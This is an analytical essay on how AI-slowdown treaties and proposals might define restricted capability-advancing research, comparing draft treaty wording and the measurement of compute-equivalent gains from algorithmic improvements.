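# Defining which machine learning research counts as capability-advancing

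## The problem a definition has to solve

Machine learning research ranges from new ways of training chatbots to better ways of reading X-rays. Some of it makes the most capable AI systems more capable, or lets a developer reach the same capability at lower cost. Several proposals to slow or halt AI development would restrict only this kind of research, so they need to define what it includes. Writing that definition is harder than it sounds. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogued 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a research ban, but left what the ban should cover outside the paper's scope.

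A limit on research usually accompanies a limit on compute, the computing work or capacity used to develop or run an AI system. The reason a compute limit needs a research limit is easiest to see in how developers build a language model.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the function's parameters, the numbers that determine what it predicts. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three technical inputs to training: data, algorithms and compute. Skilled people combine these inputs to train a model.

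Before training starts, the developer chooses an architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has and how information passes between them. Almost every current language model uses a descendant of the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. Researchers who work on architecture look for designs that let a network learn more from each operation, and this does not always require bigger machines. Sastry and colleagues point out that the transformer's inventors worked with amounts of data and compute similar to what had been available before.

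The developer also chooses an optimizer, the rule for how far and in which direction to shift each parameter after each batch of text. A better optimizer reaches the same quality of prediction in fewer steps. Someone also has to collect and clean the data. Removing duplicates and junk, or choosing texts from which the model learns more per token, can save compute, just as changing the network can.

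Pre-training, the first and most general round of training, puts these choices to work. The model predicts each next token across an enormous body of text, and the optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers follow progress with a number that goes by the name of loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

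Here n is the number of tokens in a test text that the model has not trained on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero, and worse predictions give a higher score. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats this stage as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it.

Engineers measure the work of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The total is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. Some research makes chips complete these operations faster without changing how many are needed.

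Post-training covers all later training of the same model. The developer may fine-tune it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Researchers at this stage work on the tasks, the scoring and the stability of the process. Inference is running the trained model without changing its parameters. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses more inference compute and often answers better, so researchers can still raise capability after training ends.

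### What a cap on training compute leaves open

Compute is easier to regulate than algorithms. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of power and come from very few suppliers, and an inspector can count them. An algorithm is an idea that anyone can copy, and one person's use of it doesn't limit another's. Sastry and colleagues based their case for governing compute on this contrast, and they listed algorithmic progress among the things that could weaken that case.

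Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a research group then publishes a method that reaches the same capability with half the compute. A developer who uses the method in a training run at the limit gets a model that would have needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method. The cap has in effect doubled without anyone breaking the rule.

The compute-equivalent gain, g, is the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. With the new method, a cap of C permits what a cap of g × C would have permitted before. Gains from separate improvements multiply if they do not overlap, so ten methods with a gain of 1.2 each give a combined gain of 1.2^10, or about 6. The authority could respond by lowering the cap to C/g, but it would have to know g, which may not be a single number. Scher cites findings that several of the most consequential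 innovations bring a different benefit at small scale than at large scale.

A compute cap that keeps falling also eventually reaches a scale nobody can monitor. Three Berkeley professors who argue for a pause enforced through chip production concede in Mint that an evader who trains a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training efficiency improves, and they add that more efficient algorithms would make cheating easier to hide. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that an upper limit on training compute will not pause AI development, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving.

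OpenAI's own figures suggest that models can gain much of their capability outside the pre-training run. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models that the company had trained since GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. He inferred that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki himself says that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capability without lowering perplexity, in a list of the metric's drawbacks reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. If thezvi is right, a cap that counted only pre-training compute would have missed most of the progress in those years.

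The loss has also been falling quickly since early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report a decline of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as steep. Both work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A chart of loss against release date cannot separate the effects of bigger runs and better methods, but another METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to compute efficiency. The chart deserves some caution because OpenAI tested the models on a small set of text from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

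### Who wants a line, and who does not

People who want a halt make the clearest demand for a limit on research. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that a durable halt has to cover compute, algorithms and data together, because progress in one makes up for restrictions on another. The draft treaty he builds on uses the term "restricted research" for both controlled research, which inspectors monitor, and banned research.

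In 2026 the most prominent advocates of limits asked for less than a pause. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower capability gains. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, measured partly by perplexity, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Eight days later, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but asks for "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, for an initial 60 to 90 days a developer could not use a much more capable new model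 to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Amodei would also rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards than cap compute.

Neither company proposes to define a field of research and restrict it, but Amodei's waiting period needs a similar definition, because somebody has to decide whether a given use of the new model is capability work or safety work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company makes that decision for itself. A regulator might do no better. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that the distinction will be very difficult to enforce, partly because companies know more than regulators and partly because most research will probably be a mixture of the two. The group would avoid the question by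 requiring companies to reserve a share of their compute for research that they must publish. A company that used that share to pursue capability gains would pay the whole cost and hand the benefit to its competitors.

Anthropic's own slowdown is a small example of the gap that a compute limit leaves. The company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), its smaller-scale internal research continued, and Amodei accepts that this research will make up some of the delay.

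Opponents mostly object to the slowdown itself and seldom discuss the wording. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, meaning shaping the rules to hold back its rivals. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would forgo large benefits, and these reasons would also count against a broad research ban.

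No law or treaty in force at the start of December 2026 appears to restrict algorithmic research itself. The evidence is indirect. Scher works from a draft treaty because no real one exists, and Finke, who surveys nuclear, biological and environmental agreements for comparison, treats limits on AI development as proposals. In the United States, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes a strong standalone AI bill as a goal not yet achieved, with a president who opposes binding rules and can veto them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September, is voluntary. Governments do control exports of computing hardware, but those controls apply to chips, not research.

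### Four kinds of definition and five tests

Drafters can define restricted research in four basic ways. An effect-based definition covers research that raises capability or efficiency by a stated amount. A list-based definition covers research whose topic or method is on a restricted list or, in a stricter form, research whose method is not on an approved list. A scale-based definition covers research whose experiments use more than a stated amount of compute. An actor-based definition covers research by a designated organisation or person.

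The choice of definition matters even in a simple case. Suppose a graduate student using eight rented chips finds an optimizer that halves the compute needed to train a model. An effect-based rule with a threshold below a factor of two would cover her work, but she could not have known that before running the experiment. A list-based rule would cover it if the list included optimizers. A scale-based rule probably would not cover it, and neither would an actor-based rule until a frontier developer hired her.

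Five tests help in comparing such rules. The most obvious is whether the definition covers the research that matters, which here means research that would let developers get more capability from the compute a cap allows. Missing one efficient method is worse than missing one shipment of chips, because the method, once public, is available to every developer.

A definition should also exclude research that does not advance capabilities. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, but if a ban cuts the research it covers by anywhere near that much, a safety project or medical application covered by mistake will probably not survive either.

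A definition should also let researchers tell in advance whether a project is permitted, since they could face penalties, which Scher thinks could include prison. If the rule depends on results, a researcher can't know until the experiment is over. If the rule is vague, cautious researchers will drop permitted work, while bolder ones will risk breaking the rule.

A definition also has to be one that outsiders can check, and even a precise number may fail that test, as the dispute over perplexity illustrates. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, for a total loss of 1,000. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0, and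 the one that splits it into 1,250 has a loss per token of 0.8, even though they predict the passage equally well. An inspector would have to correct for that difference before comparing either model with a common limit. Finke, writing about the conditions for relaxing a treaty, finds that conditions that are easy to verify tend to reflect the risk less accurately, and research definitions involve much the same tradeoff.

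Finally, a definition must still work when companies with money at stake relabel their research to fit a permitted category. AI Futures Project proposes that developers spend a minimum share of compute, perhaps 70 per cent, on serving outside customers, and it describes a way around this rule. A developer could arrange for an outside firm to generate training data with the developer's model and send the data back. The compute would count as serving a customer even though it helped to train the next model, so the proposal needs a further rule against buying AI-generated data. Definitions that depend on a project's purpose are especially easy to evade in this way, since researchers write the statement of purpose themselves.

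## How the treaty drafts word the restriction

Advocates of an international limit on AI development have written at least three draft treaties since 2023 that address algorithmic progress. The earliest defines it but does not restrict it. One published online with a 2025 book would restrict any research that improves capability or efficiency, and another drafted in November 2025 would restrict only research with a large effect.

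### A definition without a rule

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defined an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, architectures or other techniques that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI systems or improves AI capabilities. The definition has no minimum size for either effect, so a method that reduces compute by one per cent meets it.

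The wording about savings applies only to "advanced" systems, a term Miotti left undefined. The wording about capabilities applies to artificial intelligence in general, which the treaty defines broadly enough to include any system that learns from data. A hospital team's new technique for reading X-rays would therefore count as an algorithmic improvement, even if nobody could use it to build a better chatbot.

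The treaty would not have stopped the hospital team, because none of its operative articles uses the term. Miotti instead dealt with algorithmic progress by having the parties meet at least once a year to review and revise the compute limits, since better algorithms, and even new ways of prompting a model, reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system. The parties would not have to describe forbidden research, but a developer who finds a better method just after one meeting may be able to use it at the old limit until the next.

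### Any improvement in capability or efficiency

The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an undated model treaty. Its Article VIII restricts much the same thing that Miotti only defined. The main clause covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (a term the treaty defines separately) that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use".

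The clause doesn't specify, in words or numbers, how large an improvement must be, so a change to the optimizer that saves one per cent of training compute counts as restricted research. So does a change to the architecture that leaves training compute the same but slightly reduces the compute needed to run the finished model, because that improves the efficiency of use. Taken literally, the clause even covers fixing a memory leak in the training code.

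A student who speeds up the training of a small, outdated model meets the article's main condition if her method would also speed up the training of a frontier model. A lawyer might argue that she is free to continue because the article's opening words give its purpose as preventing research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or makes the treaty harder to carry out. But meeting any one condition is enough for the article to apply.

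The remaining conditions are defined by subject, and most have more to do with keeping the treaty enforceable than with capability itself. One covers distributed or decentralised training and training methods optimised for consumer hardware. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would struggle to find the same computing capacity spread over thousands of homes and offices. But developers already distribute nearly all large training runs across many chips, so "distributed" could apply to ordinary engineering. It could also apply to hospitals that jointly train a diagnostic model, each on its own machines, to keep patient records on site.

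Another condition covers research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. If some other approach needed far less compute, a cap on training compute would not contain it. But the condition does not require the research to improve anything. Its literal wording covers research on some of the oldest kinds of AI, such as programs that prove theorems by applying logical rules or diagnose faults from rules written by experts, because they do not use machine learning.

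The last two conditions concern hardware: advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. More efficient chips need less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Since manufacturers use some of the same processes for AI chips and smartphone chips, an engineer who improved a process for phone chips might also be doing restricted research.

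### Only significant or dramatic improvements

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a narrower draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. In the version that MIRI's *Summary* quotes, Article VIII covers only training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop such systems. It expressly permits research without these properties, as well as narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

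The wording appears to have settled. The May 2026 summary repeats both adverbs. The version of the agreement in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI does not alter the clause, since it omits the appendix with the treaty text and refers readers to the full paper.

The adverbs are the most important difference from the book's treaty, but other words have changed too. The efficiency clause now mentions only the compute required to develop a system, while the book's clause also mentions deployment and use. A method that halved the compute needed to run a finished model would probably fall outside the new clause, although a developer could use the freed compute for longer chains of reasoning and get better answers. Distributed training and chip research remain on the list. Scher and colleagues expect restrictions on paradigms other than machine learning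 to follow later, if one of them seems likely to lead to superintelligence, so the theorem provers would be unrestricted for now.

The adverbs in the November agreement would exempt a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1, since nobody would call that gain dramatic. The agreement would cover the transformer, for which the drafters cite an estimated gain of 7.2, or around two years of ordinary progress. The book's treaty would restrict both.

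The adverbs in the restriction cover sudden jumps but let small gains through, even though small gains can add up to rapid progress. According to an estimate the drafters cite, the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. Twelve separate gains of 1.1, one a month, multiply to 1.1^12, or about 3.1. A field could therefore keep up the historical rate of progress without any dramatic results, and after three years a fixed cap on compute would permit capabilities that once needed about 31 times as much. This is a serious weakness, because the drafters' own case for restricting research begins with this steady progress and only then turns to sudden jumps and new paradigms.

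An authority could respond by judging the twelve methods together, which the quoted wording does not rule out. But then no researcher could tell from her own result whether she had broken the rule, because that would depend on what eleven other people had found. The agreement's whitelist of techniques is another safeguard. It keeps a new method out of monitored training runs until the treaty's technical body accepts it, though developers could still use the method in runs too small to need approval.

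Cases between the extremes are harder to classify. A student's optimizer that halves training compute is worth between seven and eight months of progress at the historical rate. An inspector might call that dramatic, and the student's lawyer would reply that the transformer was worth more than three times as much. Neither could settle the matter from the text, because the agreement sets numerical limits for training runs but none for research. Elsewhere it uses "materially" and "substantially" for related ideas, again without figures. The drafters' notes add to the uncertainty by describing a ban on all research that might make AI systems more capable or more efficient to train, which is close to the book's wording. An official who followed those notes would restrict much research that the agreement's wording seems to permit.

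### Controlled research and banned research

A project that meets the definition may still be legal, because both treaties ban only some restricted research. The rest is controlled, meaning that governments monitor it and let the treaty's Research Controls division, a technical office with representatives from each member state, review it.

The ban covers more than doing the research itself. *If Anyone Builds It* would bar governments from assisting or encouraging banned research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The November agreement justifies similar breadth with the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop its own part of the project. A side effect is that a lecturer who explained an improvement found after the treaty took effect could be in the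 same position as the person who found it.

The difference between the two categories may matter more to the researcher than the definition, since one brings paperwork and the other could end her career. The book's Article VIII gives no criterion for telling them apart and leaves the classification to the Research Controls division, which could put the student's optimizer in either category without contradicting the text.

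The division interprets the boundaries and answers questions from researchers, organisations and governments, which could help anyone who wants to know in advance whether a project is lawful. It can also modify the definition of restricted research, and the boundary between controlled and banned research, when conditions change. Interpretation only clarifies what the rule already covers, but a modification could make a lawful project unlawful halfway through if it passes the approval procedures.

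### Thirty days and a vote

Both treaties let the Director-General, who heads the technical body, change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, the political body above the technical one, approves it.

If a group published a training method with a gain of seven that fell outside the current categories, the Director-General could restrict further work on it the same day. The restriction would not recall the paper, but it could stop laboratories from developing the idea while governments considered a permanent rule. The security risk condition makes it much easier to use this power to widen the definition than to narrow it. A safety project restricted by mistake would probably have to wait for the ordinary procedure.

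The drafts differ greatly on what happens after thirty days. *Article III* of the If Anyone Builds It draft creates a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If they cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. The quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, so six votes could be enough to keep a new definition in force. No country has a veto, so the United States or China could be bound by a research ban it had voted against.

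The November agreement starts with a council of only the United States and China, and either can block a change. Washington could let an emergency restriction expire because it affected American companies more than Chinese ones, and Beijing could do the same if Chinese companies were more affected. This veto would probably make the agreement easier for both governments to sign, but the definition can keep up with the technology only as long as the two rivals agree about what is dangerous.

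### Leaving the definition to a committee

Critics can fairly object that these treaties leave most of the definition of restricted research to a committee. The committee would be under constant pressure, because every restriction costs some company or government money, and those who lose money have more reason to lobby than the public has to resist them. If the committee gave way, outsiders might not notice, because a boundary drawn to suit a powerful laboratory can look much like one drawn on technical grounds when the treaty contains no figure to compare it with.

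The drafters reply that fixed wording would become outdated. Their example, which also appears in a note to the treaty in If Anyone Builds It, is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that was among the most advanced AI systems of 2016. It does not fit the current division into pre-training, post-training and inference. A treaty written in 2016 might have restricted programs that learn by playing against themselves and overlooked programs that predict text. The drafters also point to the American officials who routinely decide which nuclear information counts as "Restricted Data".

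This is a good reason to let somebody amend the definition, but it does not justify starting with such vague text. For training compute, the same treaties set a limit in FLOP and let the technical body propose changes, so everybody knows the current rule and can see when it changes. The drafters could have treated research the same way, replacing "dramatically" with a stated gain, if they had trusted anyone to measure it. They have conceded that they do not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

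Scher's verification paper of June 2026, which he calls early work, also leaves the boundary undefined. Yet the wording would greatly change the inspectors' job. The book's treaty would require them to look for improvements of one per cent, which could turn up in almost any experiment at a laboratory that trains language models. Under the November agreement, they could concentrate on the few projects that might produce a large gain, provided they could recognise those projects before the results came in.

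## Defining by measured gain at fixed compute

A treaty that replaced "dramatically" with a stated gain would need a way to measure that gain. Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain in 2023 to measure the benefit of post-training enhancements, and researchers have since applied it to pre-training methods.

Calculating it takes two training runs, one with the old method and one with the new, that reach the same performance:

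gain = compute used by the old method ÷ compute used by the new method

If the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 4 × 10^21, the gain is 2.5. Suppose a treaty restricted all methods with a gain above 1.5. It would restrict this method and the student's optimizer, which has a gain of 2. A method that needed 8 × 10^21 FLOP would have a gain of 1.25 and remain legal.

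The gain is simple to calculate, but the same method can show quite different gains in different experiments. Many useful methods have gains close enough to the 1.5 threshold that these differences determine whether they count as capability-advancing.

### Small gains and their product

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the gains from several changes that developers have made to language models. They trained a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older or rival version, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most swaps made little difference. SwiGLU, a newer version of the formula that a network's units apply to their inputs, had a gain of 1.17. Changing the schedule for the optimizer's step size during training made a difference of less than 5 per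 cent in compute. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, had a gain of 1.67 over plain stochastic gradient descent, which is older and simpler. Under a threshold of 1.5, AdamW would have counted as capability-advancing and the others would not.

The same threshold would permit all ten of the earlier methods with a gain of 1.2, whose combined gain is about 6 if their effects do not overlap. Such methods often do overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the changes that turned an older type of network into a modern transformer and got 21.7, but when they compared the two complete systems, the gain was only 7.9. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. They suspect that removing one part from a finished system exaggerates the part's value, because the older part that replaces it may work worse there than in the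 system it came from.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also found that the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. They combined openly published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data alone gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes alone gave a 3.7-fold gain, for a product of about 44. They report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

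Accumulation is therefore a real gap in the rule, though multiplication can overstate it. With the overlap that turned 21.7 into 7.9, ten gains of 1.2 would combine to about 3.4. With the overlap that turned 3.55 into 1.33, they would combine to about 1.5. (Both figures assume that the logarithm of the gain shrinks in the same proportion.)

A drafter could close the gap by limiting the total gain over a fixed reference recipe to, say, a factor of 3. The authority would then have to train models with combinations of methods, because it could not calculate their joint effect from the separate results, and ten methods allow 1,024 combinations. The researcher whose method came last would bear the whole restriction, however small her contribution.

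### How the gain changes with scale

A threshold also needs a stated size of training run. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor. The part above the floor, the reducible loss, usually falls as a power of the training compute C. Suppose it is aC^(−p) for the old method and bC^(−q) for the new one, where a, b, p and q are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If the old method uses C and the new one needs C′ to match it, then

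aC^(−p) = b(C′)^(−q)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/q) × C^(p/q)

gain = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

When p and q are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same for every training run. When q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute. For example, if p = 0.10 and q = 0.125, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a method with a gain of 1.2 at 10^18 FLOP has a gain of about 4.8 at 10^21 and about 19 at 10^24. The sample rule would permit this method if it were tested at 10^18 FLOP, but restrict it if it were tested with slightly more than three times as much compute. Below about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, the new method would be worse than the old one, and a researcher with a small budget might drop it.

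The rule must also specify whether the reference size is the compute used with the old method or the new one. In the formula, C is the compute of the old method, but a cap limits the run that a developer carries out with the new method. With the same constants, a run of 10^24 FLOP using the new method matches a run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP using the old, so the gain that matters for the cap is about 40, rather than the 19 found by setting C to 10^24. A treaty that referred only to "the gain at 10^24 FLOP" could be read either way, and the two readings differ by a factor of about two.

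Gundlach and colleagues found a historical case of this pattern in the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time) to transformers. They trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million, and estimated exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, respectively. By the formula above, the transformer's gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower, more demanding level. The team extrapolates a gain of about 77 at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

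This growth may explain why small-scale experiments account for so little of the past gains in efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In their own small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 10, or less than 100 after adding other researchers' estimates for the changes they had not tested. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their total rises to 3,360. Two changes supply 88 per cent of that total, measured in logarithms because gains multiply. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the "Chinchilla" rebalancing, in which developers spent more of their compute on training text and less on larger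 models, contributes a factor of 3.7.

The extrapolation is highly sensitive to its assumptions. When the team made the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent wider or narrower, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they fixed the curve differently, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the paper for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute, and adds that the dependence on scale might change with scale. Estimates this rough can still help to explain history, but a researcher could not use them to determine whether she had crossed a threshold of 1.5.

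Even differences that look negligible in an experiment would matter to the rule. The modern transformer in the study had an exponent of 0.093, and a version without the main changes since 2017 had 0.089. The team reasonably treats the gain from these changes as independent of scale, but if the small difference is real, the gain grows by a factor of about 1.8 between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to push a result that looks harmless over the threshold.

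In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if most of the benefit appears only with more compute. They tested this division on nanoGPT, a small open version of the GPT-2 language model, in sizes of about 50 and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 training steps, and they counted how many steps a modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. The last column applies the sample rule to their results.

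| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters | Exceeds 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 | Only in the smaller model |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 | Only in the smaller model |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 | No |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 | In both |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 | No |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 | No |

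Layer normalisation keeps the values inside the network in a steady range, and rotary position embeddings encode the order of the tokens. Sanderson and colleagues classify both as compute-independent, but the gains of both fell below 1.5 when the model roughly doubled in size. The two kinds of attention at the bottom of the table, which they classify as compute-dependent, harmed the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. In this experiment the gains almost multiplied. The separate gains of the first three methods in the smaller model have a product of 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48, so an authority could not assume in its calculations that gains always overlap as they did in the other experiments.

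Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped long before the roughly 600,000 steps that full training would take. The published gain of 0.96 for sparse attention at the larger size also looks wrong. The model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.418 against 3.542), so by the paper's definition its gain should be at least 1. An error like this does little harm in a research paper, but it could lead to a court case if it affected a licensing decision.

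Rotary embeddings are an example of a close case that would be hard to decide. Gundlach and colleagues, with their much smaller model, measured a gain of 1.44. Sanderson and colleagues measured 1.87 and 1.35, and calculated about 1.7 from results in the paper that introduced the method. The method would be restricted under only the two highest of these four honest estimates.

For a treaty that caps compute, the natural place to measure a method's gain is at the cap, because a method that helps only at 10^27 FLOP gives nobody an advantage while every run must stay below 10^24. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if most gains depend on growing compute, a fixed cap will hold better than historical trends suggest, and there is less need to restrict research. It cites an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, which projected a 21,400-fold efficiency gain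 between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every seven months in the first case and every thirteen in the second. At the slower rate, three years of research would multiply the effective compute available under a cap by about 7, compared with 27 at the threefold yearly improvement that the November treaty's drafters assume. However, the slower rate is for runs of 10^18 FLOP, and known methods would produce larger gains at a cap a million times higher.

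### Choosing the baseline and the yardstick

The size of a gain also depends on which older method the researcher compares against. Gundlach and colleagues tested RMSNorm, a simplified form of layer normalisation, applied before each main step of the network. Its gain was 1.87 over RMSNorm applied after each step, but only 1.09 over ordinary layer normalisation applied before each step. A team that wanted to stay below 1.5 could truthfully report the second figure.

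The choice of baseline can determine whether a field appears to be advancing. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of such models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM. It does not grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because the team assumes a constant twofold gain over that baseline. That assumption may be wrong, since Forethought points to two studies in which the gain rises with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

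A treaty could name a fixed baseline, such as a published training recipe from the year of signature. Everyone could then measure gains against the same standard, but after enough legal improvements almost any competent new recipe would exceed the threshold. If the authority instead updated the baseline every year, small gains could accumulate without limit, because each year's improvements would become part of the next baseline. Using the best method known to anyone as the baseline would avoid some of these problems, but companies often keep the best methods secret. A university group might rediscover something that a frontier developer had used for years, and the authority would restrict the work for a gain of 2 over public methods even though it added nothing to the frontier.

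The baseline's settings, called hyperparameters, also need careful tuning. They include the size of the optimizer's steps and the number of examples in each batch. Gundlach and colleagues note that a study with well-chosen settings found only a small gap between plain gradient descent and Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. They add that better settings might narrow the gains they measured. A laboratory hoping to avoid restriction could understate a new method's gain by tuning the old method much more thoroughly. An inspector would find it hard to prove bad faith, since researchers disagree about how much tuning is enough.

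Performance also needs a definition. Patel and Han compared GPT-2's recipe with a later one called NeoX at 10^19 FLOP. NeoX did worse on a set of mostly multiple-choice questions but better at predicting text that neither model had seen. Rules based on loss and on test scores would therefore rank the two recipes in opposite orders, although Patel and Han suspect that noise in the test contributed to this result. Test scores capture the post-training enhancements that loss misses, but developers can train a model to do well on a particular test.

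The ratio usually measures compute in FLOP, which leaves out savings from running the same operations faster. FlashAttention rearranges a calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data, without reducing the number of operations. Sanderson and colleagues measured a gain of 1.00 for it in their larger model, yet training time fell from 484 to 320 minutes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such savings matter just as much for cost. A rule based on FLOP suits a treaty that caps FLOP, because faster training does not let anyone exceed the cap. If the treaty instead limited the number of chips or the hours they run, the same rule would miss an improvement that lets each chip do 50% more work in the same time.

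### Advancing the frontier and catching up with it

A method can save compute without making anything new possible. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise in the highest capability developers can reach with a given amount of compute.

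Catch-up can be much faster. Once a strong model exists, developers know its capabilities are attainable and can train a smaller model on its outputs. This training can produce an enormous measured gain, but it does not by itself let a developer surpass the stronger model. Frontier progress is also harder to measure, because the measurement depends on runs that nobody has carried out, such as an enormous training run with 2012 methods.

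Under a low compute cap, restrictions should cover catch-up as well as frontier gains, even if the drafter is worried only about unprecedented systems. Forethought puts the largest current training runs at about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^24 cap in the November treaty. Developers could bring the capabilities of today's best models under the cap through catch-up alone. How long that would take depends on which estimate of progress is used.

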